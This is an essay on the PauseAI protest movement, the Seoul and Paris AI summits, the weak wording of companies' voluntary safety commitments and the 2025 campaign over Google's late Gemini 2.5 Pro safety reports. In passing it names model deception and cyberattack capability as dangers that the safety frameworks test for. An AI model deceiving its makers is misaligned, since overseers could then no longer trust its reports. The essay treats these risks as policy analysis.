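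Protests cost little to organise. PauseAI repays printing expenses and offers small grants for bigger projects, such as a large prop. In the invitation *2 PauseAI Copenhagen protest* (2025), one volunteer promised a printed sign on a wooden backing for everyone who registered, probably hot drinks, a documentary-maker to record the event, and a restaurant dinner afterwards at the Danish branch's expense. The invitation appeared on LessWrong, a forum where people have discussed the dangers of AI for many years, so its readers needed little persuading about the cause.

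Finding people outside such circles is harder. PauseAI's guide for local groups recommends starting with friends and colleagues, then approaching climate groups, trade unions, university lecturers and effective altruists. It suggests putting one volunteer in charge of each of four areas: the press, allied groups, politicians and events. It also recommends tactics other than protests. In its sample plan, an American group aims to publish 10 articles and letters in local newspapers and to generate 50 phone calls and 50 letters to members of Congress.

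Participants also agree to PauseAI's code of conduct, which has eight pledges covering non-violence, respect, safety, inclusivity, solidarity, obeying the law, personal responsibility and "action over doom". The non-violence pledge rules out verbal as well as physical aggression, on the grounds that violence is the quickest way to undermine the message. "Action over doom" asks protesters to talk about solutions rather than despair. PauseAI relies on these rules because its central organisers cannot supervise a dozen cities at once, and misconduct in any one of them could damage the whole network.

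### Present harms, extinction and sit-ins

The protesters outside the ministry in London came for different reasons. Gideon Futerman, an Oxford undergraduate, gave a speech attacking AI companies for how they treat their workers and for "literally stealing" other people's work to train their models. Tara Steele, a freelance writer, had seen demand for freelance work fall sharply since ChatGPT came out. But she told Gordon that she mainly feared what future models might do, and that experts' warnings were not reaching the public.

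Protesters with such different worries can easily join the same short protest, but their movements have often been at odds. In *One year of PauseAI UK*, the British branch describes the AI safety camp and the AI ethics camp, which concentrates on present harms, as "historically opposed".

Present harms are easier to demonstrate than future ones, and many more organisations care about them. But a government could respond to Futerman and Steele with new laws on copyright and employment, without restricting the training of larger models. The fear of losing control of a future model leads much more directly to a pause, but campaigners who emphasise it have to ask the public to worry about something that has not happened and that experts disagree about.

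PauseAI's local guide suggests talking to trade unions about automation and to climate groups about the energy used to train AI, then asking both to support a moratorium. This could bring in allies quickly, but some could lose interest once they have won better protection for jobs or the climate.

The disagreement about tactics was harder to resolve. Some activists wanted to go beyond lawful rallies to civil disobedience, such as a sit-in at a company's entrance. Elmore told Fortune that she had parted with Kirchner and Reichstadter because they were pushing for protests that broke the law. In its code, PauseAI makes every participant responsible for obeying the law and asks them to follow police instructions unless these conflict with their rights or safety.

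A dozen people blocking a door in a sit-in are harder to ignore than a dozen holding placards, and arrests make news. PauseAI claims in its protest guide that there is no evidence of protests backfiring unless they turn violent. If that is correct, it does not count against a peaceful sit-in. PauseAI's caution makes more sense as a judgement about reputation. It warns in the guide that "some people already think we're crazy", and a group that also wants meetings with ministers and members of Congress has more to lose from an arrest than one that only wants to disrupt a company. Stop AI went on to block OpenAI's doors, while PauseAI kept to lawful protest.

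### What the Seoul summit delivered

The Seoul summit was designed to be smaller than Bletchley. *The AI Seoul Summit*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, describes it as a "mini summit". President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea and Rishi Sunak chaired a video meeting of national leaders on 21 May, and ministers met in Seoul the next day. Semafor saw the much lower attendance as a sign of waning interest in safety. In *Reflections on the Seoul AI Summit* (2024), a researcher at the Institute for the Future of Work observed that companies had sent legal representatives rather than chief executives, and that civil society groups were barely present.

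Twenty-seven countries signed a new statement at the Seoul summit, but it produced no treaty and no negotiations towards a pause. PauseAI had asked companies to say they would support a pause in principle. Instead, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntary promises about how they would manage the risks of their own models. PauseAI was unimpressed and said companies had ignored earlier promises of this kind.

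The summit came somewhat closer to meeting the demand for an international agency. Ten countries and the European Union signed the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (Office of the President of the Republic of Korea, 2024). They intended their AI safety institutes, the government bodies that study and test advanced models, to work together as a network. Britain and the United States already had such institutes, and Japan, South Korea and Canada had now announced their own. CSIS regarded this as a substantial achievement because it would greatly increase what governments know about AI safety.

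The Seoul statement was about a network of researchers sharing science, whereas PauseAI wanted an agency that would approve or refuse training runs and look for secret ones. China, which the hosts had invited only to the ministers' meeting, did not sign, although PauseAI considers agreement between China and the United States essential. There is little reason to credit the protests with the network, because Britain and the United States had announced their institutes at Bletchley, six months before protesters gathered outside the ministry in London.

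The hosts also widened the agenda, although the protesters had asked for safety to come before growth. In his opening speech, Yoon said the summit would extend the discussion to innovation and inclusivity. CSIS saw some merit in the criticism that this diluted what had made Bletchley unusual.

PauseAI found the next official meeting more promising. In September 2024 the American government announced that the safety institutes would meet in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November, and the British institute arranged a conference there straight afterwards on companies' safety plans. The new network had ten members, including Kenya and the European Union. China was again left out, which PauseAI called a missed opportunity. PauseAI was disappointed with France's plans for the next summit and suspected that some officials had called the meetings because they were too, but it offered no evidence for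 this.

### Paris, February 2025

France had agreed at Bletchley to host a major summit in November 2024, but postponed it to 10 and 11 February 2025 and named it the AI Action Summit. PauseAI complained that France had dropped "the all-important 'Safety' focus" from the title. The hosts of the May summit had already dropped the word, calling their meeting the AI Seoul Summit, although PauseAI kept calling it a safety summit.

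The Paris summit's agenda changed as well as its name. French officials had told CSIS that safety would be one of five topics. PauseAI's *Next International Protest* lists the five on the final agenda, which ranged from jobs and culture to global governance. Safety no longer had its own heading, though it might fit under governance or trust. PauseAI partly blamed Anne Bouverot, who was leading the summit for France. She had dismissed "alarmist discourse" about AI, comparing the technology to calculators and fears about it to those over the Y2K bug, a date fault that people had expected to crash computers on 1 January 2000.

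The London organisers Baird and Miller were blunter in *International Paris AI Summit Protest*. They told supporters that the French government had "caved to lobbying pressure", without naming the lobbyists, and was refusing to discuss extinction. They wrote "We are angry" and asked the British government to be braver than the French.

PauseAI planned protests for 7 to 11 February in 18 places across 16 countries:

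| Region | Places |
|---|---|
| Western and central Europe | Paris, London, Brussels, Berlin, Zürich, Milan, Prague |
| Scandinavia | Stockholm, Copenhagen, Oslo, Kristiansand, Trondheim |
| North America | New York, Victoria |
| Africa | Kinshasa, Brazzaville, N'Djaména |
| Australia | Melbourne |

PauseAI published the list without details for Zürich and Milan, so some of the 18 protests may not have taken place. PauseAI's history of the movement says that the Paris protests added Kenya and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The list includes Kinshasa but no Kenyan city, so a Kenyan group may have joined late.

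Local groups adapted the day. New Yorkers could sign up for Sunday, Monday or Tuesday, according to PauseAI NYC's *NYC AI Safety Protest for Paris AI Summit (SUNDAY)*. In Canada, PauseAI's *International Paris AI Summit Protest (Victoria, Canada)* invited people to an information session by a fountain, a group photograph and a vigil at twilight. The Stockholm invitation, PauseAI's *International Paris AI Summit Protest for AI Safety (Stockholm, Sweden)*, has a heading for "Present Dangers", such as fake news and polarisation, as well as a warning of catastrophe within a few years.

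The list of places is longer than the one for May 2024, but that does not mean more people came. The only reported count is for London, where Valentine Jones found around 20 people in Parliament Square on 9 February, the same number Gordon had seen outside the science ministry nine months earlier. London was one of PauseAI's oldest groups, and if it was typical, the movement was growing by adding cities rather than by drawing bigger crowds in existing ones.

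PauseAI's demands had become more modest. In May, it had wanted ministers to begin negotiating a pause, but before Paris it mainly asked them to talk about safety. It wanted delegates to work towards treaties on the most serious risks, plan international bodies to enforce those treaties, and share good practice. The group still wanted a pause, but it did not use the word in its requests to the delegates. A petition that Vinje (2025) ran for PauseAI likewise asked the organisers and delegations to make safety the focus of this summit and later ones.

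A draft of the Paris summit's final statement leaked beforehand, and Valentine Jones reported that it showed very little progress on safety rules. Joseph Miller of PauseAI UK wanted Britain to take the lead because its AI safety institute was the biggest in the world, but the Prime Minister, Keir Starmer, did not attend. Britain and the United States then declined to sign the final declaration. Britain refused partly because ministers thought the text did too little on national security, so its decision was not simply a rejection of safety, though it also wasn't the leadership Miller had asked for.

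Investment got far more attention. Pilain, in *Paris AI Summit*, describes the event as a platform for announcing major new investments in France and for a European strategy that stressed innovation and competitiveness alongside regulation. Campaigners with other priorities also had doubts. Müller and Spielkamp (2025), who run AlgorithmWatch, a group that studies how automated systems affect people today, asked in *AI Action Summit in Paris* whether the summit had been a missed opportunity. They complained of billion-dollar promises and Big Tech parties, but were pleased that governments had begun to discuss whether AI itself is environmentally sustainable.

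PauseAI's supporters had spent nearly two years asking governments to hold summits and then to use them, but the third summit, in Paris, gave safety less attention than the first. India, whose prime minister had co-chaired the Paris meeting with President Emmanuel Macron, was to host the next one, called the AI Impact Summit.

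## What the companies promised in Seoul and how a breach can be shown

PauseAI could point to a recent example when it said that AI companies ignore their promises. At the Bletchley summit, four leading developers had agreed to let the British government's AI Safety Institute (UK AISI) test their models before release. By late April 2024, three of them had still not done so, according to a Politico report mentioned in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

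A month later, companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul. The commitments are voluntary and no court can rule on a breach, so campaigners have to prove one from the wording, much of which is vague.

### Signatories and deadline

The official text is the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), first published on 21 May 2024. The sixteen original signatories appear in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*:

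- **North America:** Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI
- **Asia:** Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, and Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, from China
- **Middle East:** G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute, both from the United Arab Emirates
- **Europe:** Mistral AI from France

Nvidia, Magic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.ai joined on 7 February 2025, as MLex (2025) reported, which made 20.

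The original signatories promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit, which opened on 10 February 2025. In a safety framework, a company sets out which severe dangers it tests for, how much risk it would tolerate and what it would do if the risk exceeded that level. The framework applies to all the company's frontier models, while a model card, which some companies call a system card, reports the results of safety tests on a single model.

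### The eight commitments

An archive copy, AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), preserves the full text as it stood that September. In plain words, the companies promised to:

1. Assess the risks of a frontier model before deploying it and, "as appropriate", before and during training.
2. Set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, explain how they chose them, and check how close their models are.
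3. Explain how they will keep risks below the thresholds, for example by changing a model's behaviour or protecting its unreleased weights from theft.
4. Set out what they will do if a model reaches a threshold. In the extreme, they will "not develop or deploy a model or system at all".
5. Keep improving their ability to do all this.
6. Abide by the first five commitments, and give people inside the company the responsibility and resources to carry them out.
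7. Tell the public how they are carrying out the first six, with two exceptions, and share further details privately with trusted bodies such as their home governments.
8. Explain "how, if at all," outsiders help to assess the risks, the framework and the company's adherence to it.

The fourth commitment comes closest to what the protesters want, because it could require a company to stop. But each company chooses its own thresholds and decides whether a model has reached them.

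None of the eight commitments requires a model card. That promise appears only in the introduction, where the signatories affirm "current best practices", including publicly reporting what their models can and cannot do. The introduction also lets companies change their approach as the science develops, if they publish their reasons.

### Where the wording lets a company off

A company that released a frontier model without assessing its risks would clearly breach the first commitment. But the words "as appropriate" make checks before and during training optional, so a company could train a far larger model and test it only after training had finished without breaching the commitment. PauseAI would consider that too late. The commitment also largely leaves companies to decide what to disclose at these earlier stages. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*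 (Belfield, 2025) discusses what they should disclose.

The phrase "as appropriate" also applies to results from external evaluation (safety testing by a body outside the company). The eighth commitment does little to make up for this, because it only requires a company to explain "how, if at all" outsiders are involved. A company that used no outside testers could keep this promise by saying so. A company that never explained whether outsiders had taken part would be in breach. A bare statement that "external testers" had helped is a borderline case, since it hardly explains how.

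Companies may withhold information from the public if publishing it would increase risk, or would reveal commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". A company could therefore leave out a test transcript that explained how to make a pathogen, but it would be in breach if it published nothing about how it applies its framework and gave no reason. The commercial exception is harder to police because the company itself weighs its secrets against the public's interest.

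Even the promise to share details privately is limited. The drafters defined a home government as that of the country where a company has its headquarters. None of the original signatories had its headquarters in Britain, although Google's AI division, Google DeepMind, is based there. So the British government, which had helped to secure the promises, had no clear claim to the private details of most of the models.

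The drafters never defined "deploying". Putting a frontier model on general sale before assessing it would be a clear breach, but letting thousands of employees use it before the assessment would probably not be. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports OpenAI's disclosure that external testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". Previews, trials and "experimental" versions also fall between internal use and general sale, and Google labelled Gemini 2.5 Pro "experimental" in 2025.

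The Seoul commitments set a deadline only for the framework, so an original signatory without a framework on 11 February 2025 had broken its promise, and anyone could check this. They set no date for a safety report on a particular model, which is the most useful omission for a company. A breach is clear only if the company refuses to publish a report. A report published three weeks after the model's release breaks no stated deadline, even though customers have been using the model without it.

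### The White House and Hiroshima promises

Campaigners also cite two earlier sets of promises that are more specific about reports. Seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made commitments to the White House in July 2023. Eight more joined that September, and Apple in July 2024. The September text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), commits companies to publish reports, including the results of their safety evaluations, "for all new significant model public releases within scope". The Seoul drafters used the headings of the White House list in their introduction but left out the sentence about reports.

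The words "within scope" limit the promise. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the scope changed. In July it covered models more powerful than the industry's current frontier, with GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the examples, but by September it covered only models more powerful than the signatory's own best. A company could then release a cheaper or slightly weaker model every month without having to report on it. The companies also intended these promises to last only until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force, so some could now argue that laws requiring safety reports have replaced them.

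The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, agreed in October 2023, recommends transparency reports for "all new significant releases". It has no comparable exemption for models weaker than a company's best, but it is "voluntary guidance" and usually uses the word "should". The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, monitors the code's use through a questionnaire that takes a company three to four hours to complete. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had submitted answers by June 2026, while Meta, xAI and Mistral had not.

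### Three late or missing reports

On 2 February 2025 OpenAI launched Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes long reports, for customers paying $200 a month. It published the system card on 25 February. OpenAI had clearly deployed the tool by the time it was selling it, but because the Seoul signatories had set no deadline for publication, the delay is better evidence that the promise was weak than that OpenAI broke it.

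In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. The Seoul signatories had defined frontier AI as general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". But a model may lead at one task and trail at another, and the definition gives no way to weigh the two. The White House promise is no easier to apply. If OpenAI was still bound by the July 2023 wording, and "frontier" meant the best models of that month, it had to publish a report on GPT-4.1. Under the September wording it had to do so only if GPT-4.1 was more powerful overall than anything else OpenAI had made.

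xAI could not use that excuse for Grok 4, which it presented as its best model in July 2025. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, noted the contrast with Musk's long-standing warnings about AI. Researchers at rival companies complained too. Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the release "reckless", and OpenAI's Boaz Barak pointed out that even the Chinese company DeepSeek published model cards, as Futurism reported. xAI had not joined the White House commitments, so the Seoul promise was the main one that critics could hold it to.

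xAI published a model card for Grok 4 in August, about six weeks after the release. Of the three cases, this is the strongest example of a company ignoring "current best practices", since xAI had put its most capable model on sale with no public account of its safety tests. Even so, once the card appeared, xAI could describe the report as late rather than missing. The company has since continued to publish. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) covers malicious use, loss of control, and help with weapons and cyberattacks.

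### How well companies kept their word

The framework deadline gave outsiders their first simple test. The Midas Project (2025), an American watchdog group, published a tracker nine days after the Paris summit opened. The group found that most of the sixteen original signatories, including Mistral, Meta and xAI, had failed to meet every part of the promise. But it credited OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, among others, with addressing serious dangers such as biological weapons and models that deceive their makers.

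More companies published frameworks later. By December 2025, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by the testing organisation METR, included frameworks from 12 of the 20 signatories. Of the other eight, six had published nothing, IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) likewise counts eight signatories that had not kept the promise, including all three Chinese companies.

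In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored the 12 published frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores were low, which they thought might be natural in such a young field. More seriously, they found that the commitments were often too vague for anyone to tell whether a company had kept them.

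Wang and colleagues tried to avoid this problem with the White House promises by dividing the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions. A company scored a point if its own publications up to the end of 2024 contained enough evidence that it had done what it promised. OpenAI scored 83%, and Apple, which had signed only in July 2024, scored 13%. The average was 53%, or 52% in another version of their work. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

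A zero in this study means the researchers found no public evidence of compliance, which is different from a breach. Companies have good reason not to describe their defences against thieves, and they had promised to publish reports under only one of the eight commitments. The method is fairer for that commitment, because the missing report is what the company promised. Even high scores are weak evidence that the promises had an effect, since a company may have scored well for things it would have done anyway.

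The Future of Life Institute's index, published in July 2026, is broader and more recent. Seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators and evidence available up to 3 June. The institute converted the grades to a scale that runs from 0 to 4.3. Its findings on the overall scores and on two of the promises were:

| Company | Signed the Seoul commitments | Published a framework | Overall score |
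|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | 2.01 |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | Yes | No | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | No | 0.87 |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | No | No | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Yes | No | 0.33 |

By then Z.ai and Mistral were almost 16 months past the deadline, and theirs were the clearest breaches in the table. Yet Z.ai scored higher than xAI, which had published a framework. Z.ai's chief executive had also signed the institute's 2025 statement against superintelligence, which no other company's leader had done.

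The overall grades are less reliable than the yes-or-no findings. The institute let its experts decide how to weigh the indicators, and it could not verify what companies said about themselves. It is also a campaigner that published the 2023 pause letter, and one of its indicators is whether companies endorsed its own statement.

Companies were also weakening the promise to stop in extreme circumstances. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* says that Anthropic's original safety framework committed it to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic replaced that policy on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive as saying it made no sense to make "unilateral commitments" while competitors were "blazing ahead". The Future of Life Institute found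 that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned similar pledges.

Campaigners would struggle to prove that any of this broke the Seoul commitments. The signatories had reserved the right to change their approach if they explained why, and Anthropic did explain. A company would clearly break the commitments if it kept developing a model after finding that the model's risks exceeded the company's own threshold and that no protection could reduce them. It could avoid this by first raising the threshold and publishing its reasons.

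### Why campaign for promises this weak?

A broken promise is much easier to prove than a forecast of extinction. A member of parliament doesn't need an opinion on superintelligence to see that a company promised a document and didn't publish it, and people who care mainly about jobs or bias can make the same complaint. A request to publish a model card is also small enough for a company to grant within days, which is useful to a movement whose protests often draw about 20 people. But publishing model cards on time would not slow any company down, let alone bring about the pause that PauseAI wants.

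The campaigners can gain something whether or not the company publishes the report. If it does, outsiders learn more about the model, and if it refuses, the campaigners have evidence that voluntary promises do not work, as Holly Elmore argued when OpenAI dropped its rule against military customers. A company that will not spend a few days on a report is unlikely to keep a promise to stop training when stopping could cost it billions.

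Some prominent supporters of the Seoul commitments also expected laws to follow. Yoshua Bengio welcomed them but said other regulatory measures would "obviously" have to accompany them. Dan Hendrycks, then xAI's safety adviser, thought they would help lay the foundation for domestic regulation.

The objection to these campaigns is that demanding that a company keep its promise implies that the promise is worth having. Wang and colleagues warn that a public commitment can create the illusion of significant action when nothing has changed, and Jimmy Pham of The Midas Project worried about companies profiting from the reputation their promises bring. There is some evidence of this. The Future of Life Institute's experts gave companies with no safety framework slightly better marks for signing safety commitments. When Computer Weekly asked Britain's science ministry when it would push for mandatory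 rules, the ministry replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

These campaigns also put the most pressure on companies that promise the most. DeepSeek and Alibaba never signed the Seoul commitments, so nobody can accuse them of breaking them. Companies might respond by promising less, although Anthropic blamed its competitors, not campaigners, when it gave up its pledge to pause.

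The objection is strongest against a campaign that ends once the company posts its report, because the company then gets credit for doing late what it had already agreed to do. It is weaker against a campaign that uses the breach to argue for a law with a deadline and a penalty. A late report is then evidence that such a law is needed, and publishing it does not meet the campaigners' demand.

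## The campaign against Google DeepMind over Gemini 2.5 Pro, March to August 2025

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a safety report. PauseAI and PauseAI UK argued that this broke the Seoul commitments. In June they protested outside Google DeepMind's London offices, and in August they published an open letter from 60 parliamentarians to DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis. Other companies had also been late with reports, but Joseph Miller of PauseAI UK told TIME that the group focused on Google because it was close by.

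### How the safety report came out

Google presented the new model as its most capable and said it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins", but also labelled it "experimental". On 3 April, nine days after the release, Tulsee Doshi, the head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that the model had no report because it was experimental. She said Google released experimental models in a limited way to collect feedback, and would publish a model card when the finished product came out. She added that Google had already run safety tests.

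But the model was already widely available. TIME later reported that Google had released it days earlier to all free users of Gemini, who numbered in the hundreds of millions. Google wrote on X that it wanted to get the model "into more people's hands asap".

On 2 April a Google DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". By 9 April, 15 days after the model's release, Google had still not published one. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, wrote that the spokesperson had not addressed their questions about whether the British or American government institutes had tested the model. Google had given UK AISI earlier generations of Gemini to evaluate, so it had little reason to withhold the answer if the institutes had tested this one.

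Google published a short model card on 16 April, day 22. The *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) compared the model with Gemini 1.5 Pro on five automated safety tests. It described the main safety limitations as a tendency to refuse harmless requests and a tone that could still be "preachy". It said Google had tested for severe dangers, but gave no results and promised a further report "soon". It did not mention any outside testers.

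Kevin Bankston, an AI governance adviser at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the document "meager". He thought the gaps suggested that Google had released the model before it finished testing, but said Google might instead have finished and decided not to publish the results until every user had access. Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, also quote Google's reply that any suggestion it had reneged on its commitments was "inaccurate". The company said it would publish a full report once per model family.

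Google published the detailed results on 28 April, 34 days after the model's release, in a 17-page update. It now mentioned "third party external testers" but did not name them. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), in the version of 9 May, covers four dangers: cyberattacks, the automation of AI research, deception by the model itself, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For each danger, Google had defined a critical capability level, at which a model might pose a significant risk of severe harm without added protections. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached none of these levels.

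Gemini 2.5 Pro did reach an alert threshold for cyberattacks, which Google sets well below the critical level so that it has time to respond. In one set of hacking tests, the model solved 75 of 76 easy challenges, 10 of 13 medium ones and 1 of 13 hard ones. Google said it would test models more often and speed up its work on protections. It disclosed the result, which was not alarming in itself, more than a month after the public began using the model.

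Google published a longer technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), in June. According to PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, none of the documents Google published between April and June named the outside testers or said whether any government had taken part.

### The protest of 30 June

PauseAI called its protest for Monday 30 June, 97 days after the release. It made three demands of Google DeepMind:

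1. Treat a model as deployed as soon as the public can use it.
2. Publish a timeline for releasing safety reports on all future models.
3. State, for each release, which government agencies and independent organisations are testing the model, and exactly when.

In the invitation, PauseAI called a moratorium its "ultimate goal" but said it needed "basic accountability" now. It conceded that current models were not dangerous enough to cause mass destruction. But if companies could ignore their promises while the risks were low, PauseAI saw little hope of holding them to account once the risks were much higher.

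The protesters staged a mock trial of Google outside DeepMind's offices in King's Cross. Loubser interviewed several of them for the local newspaper, the Islington Tribune, in *Stark warning from protesters calling for AI pause*. Ella Hughes, who organised the protest, said Google needed "a big reminder that people are paying attention". Louis Bergman, who lobbies the US Congress about AI and had flown in from Philadelphia, wanted AI companies to face the same regulation as "a meat packer or a hairdresser". He also complained that nobody was looking at the models before companies released them. This overstated the case against Google, which by then had published its own test results and said that outsiders had helped.

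PauseAI had promised its biggest protest to date, "with more than 100 attendees", and its event page listed 100 people as going. Afterwards PauseAI called it its biggest protest yet, but neither PauseAI nor Loubser said how many people came. People who register for a free event often don't turn up, so 100 is a poor estimate of attendance. Even 50 would have been more than twice the 20 or so who had come to Parliament Square before the Paris summit.

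The Tribune covered the protest before and after it happened. Loubser mentioned the Seoul promises only briefly, because the protesters she interviewed talked mostly about extinction and jobs. Tom Bibby, who handled PauseAI's communications, told her that "if anyone builds it, everyone is going to die" was an incredibly likely scenario. Hughes said that law graduates in Germany were struggling to find work because firms were using AI for entry-level tasks. Publishing Google's model cards on time would not reduce either problem. A reader of the local paper would have learned more about the protesters' wider fears than about the campaign's specific complaint.

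Google DeepMind told the Tribune that it would "continue to evolve our model testing and reporting". Foot had printed an identical statement from the company three days before the protest.

### How PauseAI softened its account of the promise

While preparing the protest, PauseAI changed its description of what Google had promised. In the first version of its web page, PauseAI (2025) said Google had pledged to test its models "with independent third-party evaluators before release". It also said Google appeared to have violated all three sets of commitments it had made: the Seoul commitments, the White House promises and the G7's Hiroshima code. PauseAI told Google to "conduct proper external testing" before releasing a model.

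In the later invitation, PauseAI said only that Google had promised to consider outsiders' results "as appropriate" and had broken the White House and Hiroshima promises "at least in spirit". PauseAI now asked for timely reports on whatever testing Google did before deployment, and no longer asked for external testing before release.

The later wording is closer to the Seoul text. Under the first version, Google would have broken its promise by releasing a model that no outsider had tested, whereas the actual text allowed it to decide that outside tests were not appropriate. But the stronger claim had already spread. On 27 June Foot reported the group as saying that companies had promised to let independent bodies test models before release.

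Both versions of the invitation mistakenly say that Google signed the Hiroshima code in 2025. Nolan and Kahn report that Google committed to it around the time of the G7 meeting in October 2023.

### The letter from parliamentarians

PauseAI volunteers emailed their members of parliament and asked them to sign a letter to Hassabis. PauseAI UK shared the letter with TIME in advance and published it on 29 August, 157 days after Gemini 2.5 Pro's release. TIME reported 60 signatories, and the list in PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) later grew to 63, from more than ten parties. Four civil society organisations also backed the letter.

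Of the 63 parliamentarians who signed the letter, only 14 were members of the House of Commons, which has 650 seats. Another 22 sat in the House of Lords, including two bishops, and 27 belonged to the devolved legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, which do not make Britain's technology policy. Still, the signatories included politicians who seldom agree, such as the Green MP Carla Denyer and the Conservative MP Sir Desmond Swayne. The best-known included Lord Browne, a former defence secretary, and Baroness Kidron, who campaigns on digital rights.

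The signatories accused Google of "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public" and repeated the protesters' three demands. They mentioned the risk of extinction but did not ask for a pause or even a law. This probably made the letter easier to sign. The Bishop of Oxford, Steven Croft, told TIME that Google was behaving like a carmaker that sold a vehicle and then asked the public for feedback when the brakes failed.

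Miller wanted more than the letter requested, telling TIME that voluntary commitments were "just not working" and that it was time for "real regulation". Peter Kyle, the minister responsible for AI, had said during the 2024 election campaign that he would "require" leading companies to share their safety tests. By February 2025 the government had reportedly delayed its plans in order to align with the Trump administration's lighter approach. PauseAI UK addressed its letter to the company, though Kyle's unkept promise might have made a stronger subject for a letter from legislators than Google's.

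Google DeepMind replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those from Seoul. It said that UK AISI and other outside testers had checked its models, and that Gemini 2.5 was "no exception". Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*, reported the same statement. (Both Nolan and TIME place the Seoul summit in February 2024, but it took place in May.)

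Google told TIME that the outside testers included Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, and that UK AISI had received Gemini 2.5 Pro only after its public release on 25 March. In April, Google had not answered Fortune's question about the institute.

### Did Google break its word?

PauseAI's background document for the letter, *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, accuses Google of violating the spirit of the first Seoul commitment, on risk assessment before deployment, and of "explicitly" violating the eighth, on the role of outsiders. These accusations depend on several premises, some much stronger than others.

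The first premise, that the commitments applied to Gemini 2.5 Pro, is hard to dispute. Google had signed them. In the April model card it called Gemini 2.5 Pro its "most advanced model for complex tasks", so it could not argue, as OpenAI did about GPT-4.1, that the model was not at the frontier.

PauseAI also has to show that Google deployed the model on 25 March. Google's best defence is that the Seoul signatories never defined deployment, and that an experimental version is not a finished product. But the first commitment concerns risk, and an unfinished model can do as much harm as a finished one if just as many people can use it. Google also weakened the distinction itself. In the May model card, it explained that the model it had called "Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview" in April was the experimental version of 25 March. Google therefore eventually published a model card for the same model that,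 according to Doshi, did not yet need one.

It is harder to show that Google failed to assess the risks before release. The company has consistently said that it ran tests beforehand, and nobody has produced evidence that it did not. In the May card, it argued that its tests of the previous generation, Gemini 2.0, had made it confident that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach a critical level. Google sets each alert threshold far enough below the critical level that, when one model stays under the threshold, it assumes no model developed before the next round of tests will reach the critical level. If that assumption is sound, tests of an older model count as an assessment of a newer one.

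The assumption held for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which stayed below every critical level. But the model reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks, which suggests that much of the safety margin had gone within one generation. Google also didn't say when it had run the tests for severe dangers on Gemini 2.5 Pro itself. In April it wrote that it had run a range of evaluations "prior to release", but by 9 May it had removed those words. The new card covered two versions of the model, so this may have been ordinary editing, but it left readers with less information about the timing. PauseAI was right to claim only a breach of the commitment's spirit here.

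The complaint about outside testing is also weakened by the words "as appropriate" in the Seoul text, and Google can reply that it did use some outside testers. Giving UK AISI the model after the release is hard to reconcile with the idea of testing before deployment, and with the promise leading developers made at Bletchley to let the institute test models first, but it does not clearly break the Seoul text. TIME did not report whether Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis had the model before the public did.

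The model cards show why outside testers matter. Google replaced some of its automated safety tests between April and May. On the old tests, the version released in March was 12.6% better than Gemini 1.5 Pro at following instructions safely, and on the new ones it was 4.3% better. Google warned readers not to compare the two sets of results. But because Google designed the tests, ran them and reported the scores itself, readers cannot check which results are more accurate.

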